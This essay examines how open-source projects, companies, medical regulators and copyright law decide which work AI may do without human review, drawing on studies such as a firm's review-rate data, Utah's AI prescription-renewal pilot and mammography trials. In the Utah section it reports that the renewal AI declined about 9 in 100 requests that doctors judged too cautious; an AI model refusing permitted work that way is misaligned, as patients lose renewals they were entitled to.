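Zig and Scala are programming languages with open-source compilers. Zig's maintainers reject any code or prose that a language model wrote, while the maintainers of the Scala 3 compiler accept code written with AI. This difference doesn't clearly support the institutional explanation, even though contributors to both projects can use the same models. Zig is newer and less common than Scala, so models have had less Zig code to learn from and may write it worse.

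The Linux kernel and QEMU, a program that imitates one computer's hardware on another, are a better match. Both consist mostly of C code, use the same family of licences, and require the Developer Certificate of Origin. In June 2025 QEMU's maintainers decided to decline AI-generated code because they doubted that contributors could honestly certify where it came from while the law on AI output was unsettled. Kernel developers faced the same uncertainty but let the human submitter certify the code. A difference in what AI can do probably doesn't explain why the two projects interpreted the same certificate differently.

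Copyright is only one of the reasons projects give for restricting AI. Hora and colleagues mention the specific copyright worry that a model may reproduce code from its training data almost word for word, making the project liable for copying it. A more capable model might do this less, but the ownership of the rest of its output would still be unsettled.

Of these reasons, concern about quality depends most directly on how capable the models are. The maintainers of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI systems, warn that language models easily produce pull requests that look correct but have major flaws. They still encourage contributors to use AI, so the same concern can lead to guidance in one project and a ban in another. If models stop making such mistakes, the concern should disappear.

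Reviewers' time is a separate problem. The maintainers of Immich, an app for storing photos, ask people not to submit AI-generated pull requests because these take too much back-and-forth. Suppose a volunteer can review 20 pull requests a week. If 20 arrive and half are good, she merges ten. If 100 arrive because of AI and a fifth are good, she can still review only 20, so she merges about four of the 20 good ones. If the AI improves until half are good again, she merges about ten and leaves about 40 good ones unread. Better AI solves her problem only if it also makes each pull request quicker to check.

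Better AI would not satisfy a maintainer who objects to it on principle. Mastodon's maintainers explained their policy by citing the importance of "genuine human interaction". The author of copyparty, a file-sharing program, describes it as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software". Values can also influence smaller rules. Kernel developers recently stopped requiring contributors to name the AI model they had used, partly to avoid giving its maker free advertising.

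### A company that doubled its output

Firms can forbid their programmers to use AI or tell them to use it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much anyone used them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, during which they opened 196,212 pull requests.

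The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months, and estimated that AI raised output by about 46%. The doubling also includes changes that affected everyone at once, some of which may have come from AI too. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

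By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many of them as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. People reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, and reviewers commented on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%.

Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests:

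| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as much code as before, but they couldn't keep up with the growth in code. Most of the extra reviews were approvals with no comments. If some of those reviewers only clicked a button, the AI had the real authority over the changes they approved.

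Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures would miss serious failures and code that becomes harder to maintain over time. Perhaps human review had been catching few bugs, or perhaps the bugs haven't surfaced yet.

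This case gives some support to both explanations of the line. Output barely changed when the target was announced, and grew as individual developers used AI more. The share of AI-authored code rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, as the capability explanation predicts, although the company was also expanding its own use of AI at the time. But the company chose to reduce human review. It could have kept the old standard and accepted slower growth. Instead, it began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which didn't require any outside body's agreement.

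Other organisations show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this share has hardly changed since early 2024. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

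### Code that nobody reads

Some programmers have deliberately stopped reading AI-written code. The best known is Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write readable code. In July 2026 he wrote that his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents", since he couldn't otherwise benefit from their speed. Instead, he makes the code pass a long series of automated tests and quality checks.

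One of these checks, mutation testing, shows why he might trust the results. Suppose a shop gives 10% off orders of $100 or more. An agent writes the code and two tests, which check that a $50 order costs $50 and a $200 order costs $180. The mutation tool then introduces a bug, for example by changing "$100 or more" to "more than $100", and runs the tests again. Both still pass, so the tool has found a gap that a person reading the code could easily have missed, and the agent must add a test for an order of exactly $100.

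But if the shop's owner also meant to exclude gift cards and never mentioned it, no mutation will reveal the mistake, because the code and the tests follow the same incomplete instructions, as with the beam design that left out the archive. Reading the code may not reveal it either, unless the reader knows about the gift cards.

According to Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), Martin has compared not reading the code to not reviewing a compiler's output. Sebastian Hans (2026), in *Understanding how software works*, explains why many programmers reject the comparison. A compiler follows a written specification and applies the same rules every time. If its output is wrong, an expert can find the cause and fix it permanently. A request in ordinary English has no such specification, and a language model may turn the same request into different code tomorrow. This is a good objection to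 trusting the model itself, but it is weaker against Martin's position because he relies on the tests, which can be as strict and repeatable as a compiler.

He still uses his own judgement. In August he wrote that directing the agents took all his engineering skill, "even though I barely look at the code" (Goldsmith, 2026, *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*). A beginner who copied his method might not know which tests to ask for.

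The programmer Mark Seemann has changed his mind about part of this. In March 2026, in *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), he asked how anyone could know that software worked if they had never looked at the code, and argued that having language models write the tests didn't solve the problem. By October he had accepted that reading code was never foolproof. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, now sees no inherent barrier to a process in which people neither write nor review the code. It only has to make fewer mistakes than the human process it replaces. (He also notes that Martin has since retreated somewhat from his July method.)

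Seemann's remaining objection is about liability. Even an excellent process will sometimes release a serious bug, and a court will look for the person who approved the release. It can't imprison a language model, and he thinks the model's maker will reply that nobody should have used it without supervision. As a warning, he cites James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's cheating on emissions tests. But Liang had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud. His case shows that courts will punish an individual engineer for an organisation's wrongdoing, but it doesn't show that they will imprison someone for an unintentional bug.

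Negligence is the more likely charge, and Learned Hand's test suggests that leaving code unread is negligent when reading it would cost less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose the automatic tests leave a one in 1,000 chance of a bug that would cost $50,000, an expected loss of $50. If reading the code costs $200 and would catch half of such bugs, it saves only $25 on average, so skipping it is reasonable. If the bug would cost $50 million, reading saves $25,000 on average, and skipping it is negligent. Leaving code unread can therefore be reasonable for a shop's website but negligent for a machine that delivers radiation to patients.

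Other programmers draw similar distinctions. In *Software 2.0*, a developer reports that he rarely reviews the code of a tool he uses in production to break computer commands down into their parts. He can do this because the task is narrow and quick feedback shows whether the code works, but he adds that most projects lack these properties. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that nobody can own code they don't understand, but accepts three exceptions: prototypes, software for personal use and cyberattacks. In the first two, little depends on the code or the author bears most of the loss. Attackers don't need to read their code because the damage falls on somebody else.

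A company can also decide that none of its people will read the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses StrongDM, a security company where agents wrote the code, the tests and the replicas of other companies' services on which the tests ran. It argues that this makes it hard to trace an error to a responsible person. A customer with a claim can sue StrongDM without identifying that person. The harder problem is within the company, because a firm that can't tell which decision caused an error will struggle to prevent similar errors.

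### What developers want to keep

Most developers are more cautious than Martin. For *What Should I Do?* (2026), Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues asked 860 Microsoft developers in 2025 where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they didn't want it to handle. They wrote 35 guidelines based on the answers. Some describe a use for AI and what developers should demand of it, while others limit or prohibit its use. In August and September 2026, they showed the guidelines to another 258 developers, 217 at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer.

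On average, the second group considered 91% of the guidelines relevant to their work and wanted to adopt 89%. In describing how they would apply them, they generally planned to delegate work they could verify and keep judgement and accountability for themselves. This fits the capability explanation's emphasis on how much effort verification takes, but being better at it than a machine isn't why people keep accountability.

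Support for the guidelines may be weak evidence of how developers behave. Agreeing that one should use good judgement is easy, and only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers invited to take the second survey responded. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers were also still formally responsible for judging code, but they increasingly approved it without comment.

The comparison with Pfizer could have shown whether working in a regulated industry changes what developers want to keep. Choudhuri and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the companies, but with only 41 people at Pfizer, the survey could have detected only large ones.

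The interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* give a better idea of what limits AI where a failure could kill someone. About a third of the 18 people interviewed work in safety-critical or regulated fields. One, a software architect for driver-assistance systems, has to keep failures to about one in 100 million hours of operation. Testing alone can't practically establish that rate. To be 95% confident of it, a company would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, which would take 1,000 cars running day and night about 34 years.

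Reading the code can't establish it either. Engineers in such fields also restrict what each component can do and add backups in case one fails, so no single piece of code has to be that reliable. This helps explain why several of the safety-critical organisations let AI complete code only inside components that people have defined. Similarly, a consultant on underwater vehicles said his customer wanted a vehicle that would run by itself at the press of a button, and the project required splitting this into 250 parts that engineers could test.

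Other organisations in the study have adopted AI faster than they have written rules for it. At one government ministry, 94% of staff use generative AI every day while officials are still writing the policies. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI generates 22% of the production code.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Firms can also tighten their rules after something goes wrong. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. According to the Fortune article *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the report attributed this plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's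 technology.

Amazon told Fortune that it doesn't require senior sign-off for these changes, and said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements were false. Whether the rule ever took effect is unconfirmed, though many people have cited it as an example of a company putting humans back in charge.

There is better evidence that Amazon tightened its controls in other ways. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that the measures affected about 335 systems and were a temporary, 90-day reset. According to The Stack, Amazon's cloud business had separately begun to require peer review for access to its live systems after an incident in December 2025.

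Amazon's account of the cause also differs from the one in the documents. An early version of a document for Treadwell's meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to user error and to systems that let the error spread too far.

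The engineer may well have been careless. But the company's AI gave the wrong advice and the person who followed it got the blame, which is also how a moral crumple zone would look from outside. To judge whether the blame is fair, we would need to know how much time the engineer had and whether the AI showed where its advice came from.

A sign-off rule might not have helped, either. A rule covering only changes that AI had helped to write would have missed a change that an engineer made by hand on an AI's advice. Extending it to all changes would have given the senior engineers a lot to review. At the rate in He and colleagues' study, six junior engineers would produce about 265 pull requests a month, or nearly 13 per working day. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take a senior engineer more than four hours a day.

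## Medicine: when a licensed person must decide

The law reserves many medical decisions for licensed people, so a hospital has less choice than Amazon, which can decide whether a senior engineer must approve a change to its website. Researchers have also tested medical AI in trials with tens of thousands of patients, so medicine allows an unusually close comparison between what AI can do and what the law lets it do.

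### Licences, scope of practice and devices

A state board licenses each American doctor and can take the licence away. Scope-of-practice laws set out what each licensed occupation may do, so a dental hygienist can clean teeth but usually can't diagnose decay. Medical products need separate permission. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a program for a stated medical use, such as helping a doctor find tumours.

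Having one of these permissions doesn't grant the others. The FDA has cleared Transpara, a program that looks for breast cancer, to help doctors read mammograms. But a radiologist's licence doesn't allow her to let the program read mammograms alone, because federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret each one, however accurate the program is.

States can also move work between people without giving AI any permission. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Utah has approved a 12-month test of whether dental hygienists can make certain diagnoses without a dentist, using an AI that reads X-rays. If the test succeeds, the AI will have shifted decisions from dentists to hygienists, much as the CT scanner shifted some from radiologists to technologists.

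### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this double reading with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. The AI program Transpara scored each woman's images for risk. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the program's help in spotting suspicious areas.

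| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is diagnosed after a clear screening but before the next screening is due. The third row is calculated from the first two. With AI, for example, screening found 6.4 of the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5%.

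The gain came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might not have appeared until a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives an expert panel's view that the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were invasive, small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

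The 12% drop in interval cancers means that about 82 women had one instead of 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and found that it was not.

AI cut the number of mammogram readings by 44.2%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. When two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, 100 women need 200 readings. With AI they needed about 112, which works out to one reader for 88 women and two for the other 12.

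At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so it doesn't measure how AI performs alone. It shows that most women in such a programme don't need a second radiologist. That finding is less useful in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. The software nearly halved radiologists' reading in Sweden, but using it to replace a reader at an American clinic would usually leave no radiologist reading the mammogram, which federal rules forbid.

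### Reading without a radiologist

The best evidence on AI alone comes from another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI system examined the same women's mammograms. For every 100 cancers the two radiologists found, AI alone found 98 (95% confidence interval 93 to 104), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But the AI only picked out suspicious mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists then discussed these in a conference before the clinic called any woman back.

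AI has done even better in laboratory tests. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on images from earlier studies. It also reports that AI beat radiologists on average in such tests, but did about as well as radiologists had done in actual screening. Radiologists may do worse in laboratory tests because they read less carefully when no patient depends on the answer, or because the test set contains far more cancers than they normally see.

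The result also depends on whether the AI is compared with one radiologist or two. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, the first radiologist found 63.7% of cancers and two together found 73.9%. An AI that found 70% would find more cancers than the first radiologist but fewer than the two together.

For some other tasks, regulators already let AI work alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. An assistant in a family doctor's office takes the photographs, and the program decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. In the trial that supported its application, the program caught 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the rest.

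In 2022, a program called ChestLink received a CE mark in Europe to report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal, without a radiologist. A CE mark lets a company sell a device, but national rules on who may report an X-ray still apply. When Danish researchers tested ChestLink on about 1,500 patients, it flagged 99% of the abnormal X-rays, but its confidence score was high enough to clear only 28% of the normal ones, so a radiologist would still have had to read more than 90% of all the X-rays.

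IDx-DR is allowed to decide alone, though it isn't obviously better at its task than the best mammography AI is at reading mammograms. One likely reason is that the alternative is often no examination at all, since family doctors' offices rarely have an eye specialist and many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination. This is consistent with the capability explanation, because buyers care whether the AI improves on what patients would otherwise get. But IDx-DR also took work from hardly anyone, so few people had a reason to oppose it.

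### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has gone further and let an AI system renew prescriptions, which only licensed people could do before. The state announced the pilot, which uses software from the company Doctronic, in January 2026. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

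The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) originally covered renewals of 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances. The AI can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and symptoms. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the case to a doctor. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price of a renewal as $4. A video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39.

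Doctors step back in stages. The original contract required them to approve each renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, check every decision afterwards for the next 1,000, and then review 5–10% each month. The state has since tightened these terms by requiring 250 renewals for each group of drugs before that group can advance, and by removing two drugs from the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

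Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Neither doctor found renewal appropriate | 2 |
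| AI declined and the doctor agreed | 19 |
| AI declined and the doctor thought it too cautious | 9 |

These doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. They judged the cases from information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it didn't ask about. Automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes it hard to decide how often an AI must agree with reviewers to pass. For a separate pilot on psychiatric drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. If two good doctors agree on 91% of such cases, an AI as good as either of them would fail.

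Agreement is also weak evidence about rare harm. If 250 renewals pass without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 renewals without a serious injury. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses.

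Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor, who has approved either that renewal or the protocol the AI follows. In the later stages, a doctor's name will therefore appear on renewals that no doctor saw before they reached the pharmacy. An American engineer who sealed drawings without seeing them first would probably lose her licence. Utah leaves formal authority and responsibility with the doctor but gives the AI most of the real authority. It also requires the companies in the pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, and patients keep their right to sue.

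Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal in advance. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the wider programme. One newer pilot lets an AI diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, with two doctors approving each prescription at first.

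Utah allowed Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions by waiving a rule, not because the software had suddenly improved. The software would probably work just as well in the next state, where it isn't allowed to renew them. But Utah officials did choose a narrow task that AI already seemed able to do, and they made each further step depend on its results.

### Laws that reserve therapy and insurance denials

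Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may use AI for paperwork, but AI may not talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions, and a licensed professional must review any treatment plan it drafts. A Nevada law that took effect in July 2025 bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. A 2025 Utah law allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and limit their use of personal information.

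People in all three states can use the same models, so a difference in capability can't explain these laws. The evidence was also too thin to settle the matter. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, adults who used a therapy chatbot for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list. But the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist, and researchers monitored the conversations and could step in. Depending on how cautious they are, legislators could take this as a reason to wait or to run a pilot.

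Insurance laws often reserve denials for people but let software approve claims. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. In September 2025, Texas banned automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Treating denials and approvals differently makes sense as a way to protect patients, because a wrong denial can harm a patient's health, while the insurer bears the cost of a wrong approval.

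Whether a licensed person's signature protects patients depends on how long she spends reviewing each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a simple matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. A law that requires a doctor's decision but sets no minimum review time could leave such a system almost unchanged.

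### Protecting patients or protecting doctors

The slides for Utah's medical board include the more radical possibility of licensing AI much like a physician. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would police it afterwards.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, rejects this. In November 2026 it announced new policy under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Policies it adopted in June treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. They also oppose letting AI replace physicians in reviewing insurance coverage (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*).

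Some AMA members wanted to go further. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal that cites Doctronic, called for model laws to stop AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing and to prevent the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI.

The case for these limits is that patients can't easily judge medical care. If an AI keeps renewing a blood pressure drug that has begun to damage someone's kidneys, the patient may feel nothing for months. A licence requires years of training before a doctor can make such decisions, and a medical board can revoke it if the doctor makes them badly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued along these lines when it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April. It wrote that each refill requires a fresh look at the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one patients may spend years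 on the wrong treatment.

Critics can answer that doctors are protecting their professional territory. The $4 renewal competes with a paid visit, and the board complained in its letter that the state hadn't consulted it before the launch. Doctronic also says in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, the AI asks more questions than many of the doctors it would replace, and the board is holding it to a standard those doctors don't meet.

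This comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because one who renews a prescription without calling the patient may have treated her for ten years and have her test results on file. Doctronic's AI starts with a photograph of a bottle, a list of prescriptions and whatever the patient tells it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' health records and compares the pilot with how other renewals happen. State officials later listed better access to records among the improvements to the pilot.

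The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials noted that the board's role is advisory and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They denied having any financial interest in the result. Their point about doctors was true but left much of the objection unanswered, because the pilot is meant to test whether renewals can go ahead without a doctor approving each one. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

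Doctronic also has a financial interest in approving more renewals, because doing so would bring in more customers. One of its chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more, since doctors had found many of its refusals too cautious. That change may also be medically sound.

A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, so it is more useful to ask what each motive predicts. If doctors mainly want to protect patients, good evidence that the AI is safe should change their position. Utah could test the AI's safety by randomly assigning patients to AI or ordinary renewals and counting drug reactions, missed doses and hospital visits. If the AI did as well or better over several years, including for patients with complicated illnesses, continued opposition would look more like self-interest. If the AI did worse and its supporters carried on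 regardless, their support would look more like self-interest too.

The AMA's current position is partly open to evidence. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, describes an October framework under which AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence. This is compatible with the November policy if the AI earns that authority under a doctor's licence and never gets a licence of its own. Doctors would then stay in charge, and perhaps keep the income. Memphis Medical News' *AMA Strengthens Opposition to Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2026) reports that in June the AMA also strengthened its policy that physicians should own and control medical practices. The AMA says it aims to protect doctors' judgement and patients' care from corporate influence, but the policy would also keep the profits of a cheap AI service with doctors.

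Another test is whether doctors apply the same standard to human competitors. The AMA has long opposed letting nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision. A 2018 Cochrane review of 18 randomised trials found that patients who saw nurses instead of doctors in primary care probably did about as well or better, which suggests that patient safety isn't the AMA's only concern. But a 2022 study of emergency departments for US veterans found that patients of nurse practitioners stayed longer and had more preventable hospital admissions than patients of doctors. This gives the AMA some evidence for its position, at least for harder cases.

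The board's objection to losing renewals is some evidence that it was worried about safety, or about what AI would be allowed to do next. American doctors usually can't bill for a renewal on its own, and many find the paperwork exhausting. The English lawyers and accountants whom Faulconbridge and colleagues studied readily gave up their dull work and defended the interesting part. Doctors who wanted only to protect their income and status should likewise be glad to hand over renewals, unless they need them to bring patients in for visits.

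### When a jury judges a doctor who overrode the AI

A doctor who commits malpractice may have to pay the injured patient. The question in most cases is whether she acted as a reasonable doctor would have. Two experiments suggest that an AI's advice changes how ordinary people answer it.

In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who didn't. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor.

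In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, about 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. That last figure fell to about 50% when the researchers told participants how often the AI's alarms were false.

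These participants read a short description of a case, whereas real jurors hear from experts and deliberate. Still, a radiologist who knows about such results has a reason to defer to the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. Ordering another scan may take up an afternoon of the patient's time, but if she overrides the AI and a bleed turns up, she may lose a lawsuit. Fear of a jury can therefore push her towards letting the AI make a decision that the law gives to her.

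Making the developer liable would reduce this pressure where the AI acts alone. The company behind IDx-DR accepted responsibility for the program's diagnoses and bought malpractice insurance. The AMA has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should do this. Utah also keeps a doctor's name on each prescription, so an injured patient could probably sue both the doctor and the AI's developer.

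### Who gets paid

Payment rules can stop a clinic from handing work to AI even when licensing law would allow it. An insurer that pays a doctor to interpret a scan may pay nothing when software interprets it. Doctronic avoids the problem by charging patients directly. Utah's slides list payment among the policy questions people have asked the state to examine.

The AMA also has influence here, because it maintains the billing codes that American doctors and insurers use. In 2021 it added a code for retinal examinations that software analyses without a doctor. This is a good reason to doubt that the AMA blocks all AI that works alone, though these examinations, done in family doctors' offices, took little income from its members.

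How insurers pay may matter as much as whether they pay. Suppose a clinic earns $40 when a doctor reads a scan and nothing when AI reads it. It loses $40 on every scan it gives to the AI, minus what it saves on the doctor's time. A clinic paid a fixed yearly sum per patient receives the same amount either way, so it gains by using the AI whenever the AI costs less than the doctor. Two clinics with the same software and licensing law could divide the work differently because of how they are paid.

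## Authorship: how much human contribution counts

US copyright law protects only what a person created, so the Copyright Office has to decide which parts of a work came from a person and which from a machine. This is harder than an insurer's decision about whether to pay for a scan, which may depend only on whether a doctor read it.

The word "author" covers writing a text, owning it and being responsible for it, which usually go together. Suppose a ghostwriter writes a politician's memoir. She is its author in the sense that matters most to copyright, because she wrote the sentences. Her contract gives the politician ownership, so he can sell the film rights. If the book libels a former colleague, the politician and the publisher will probably be liable, although neither chose the words. If an AI had written the book instead, the politician would be just as responsible for the libel, but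 he might have no copyright to sell.

### Instructions and expression

Copyright protects expression, such as particular words or brushstrokes, but not ideas. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. He admitted that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the requirement was unconstitutional, according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright*. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. The judges noted that copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to the author's widow or children, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright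 Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

US law treats an employer as the author of work its employees do as part of their jobs, so a company can be the legal author of code its employees write. But a person still has to create the code.

Thaler's case was easy because he said that no person had made the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office dealt with the harder cases in January 2025, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output. One of its examples was a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the AI filled in the cat's pose, its expression and the clothes under its robe, which the prompt hadn't specified, and added a human hand that nobody had asked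 for.

Courts had already faced the same problem with people who commission work from others. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a case in which a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the code, because she had supplied only ideas. Another court reached the same result for a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan. But a man who gave a printer his maps and detailed directions for combining them could be the author of the result, because the printer only had to follow the directions. By this reasoning, someone who tells an AI what a program should do is more like the woman than the man with the maps.

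### One prompt, 624 prompts and a paintbrush

If an architect types one sentence into an image generator and uses the first picture of a proposed library that appears in her brochure, she has no copyright in the picture, and a rival can put it in its own brochure.

If someone repaints the sky, redraws the roof and adds a crowd in an AI-generated image, she owns the copyright in those changes, but others could still copy the parts she left alone. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, quotes the Copyright Office's guidance that a person can also earn protection by selecting or arranging AI material creatively enough.

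A court is now considering whether someone who writes hundreds of prompts can claim copyright in the resulting image. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair, and says he entered prompts at least 624 times. He then touched up the picture in Photoshop and tried to register all of it. The Copyright Office offered to register his additions if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had made. He refused and sued in September 2024.

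The Office doesn't treat the number of prompts as support for his claim. Its report, in a passage the National Law Review quotes, compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more images to choose from but no more control over any of them.

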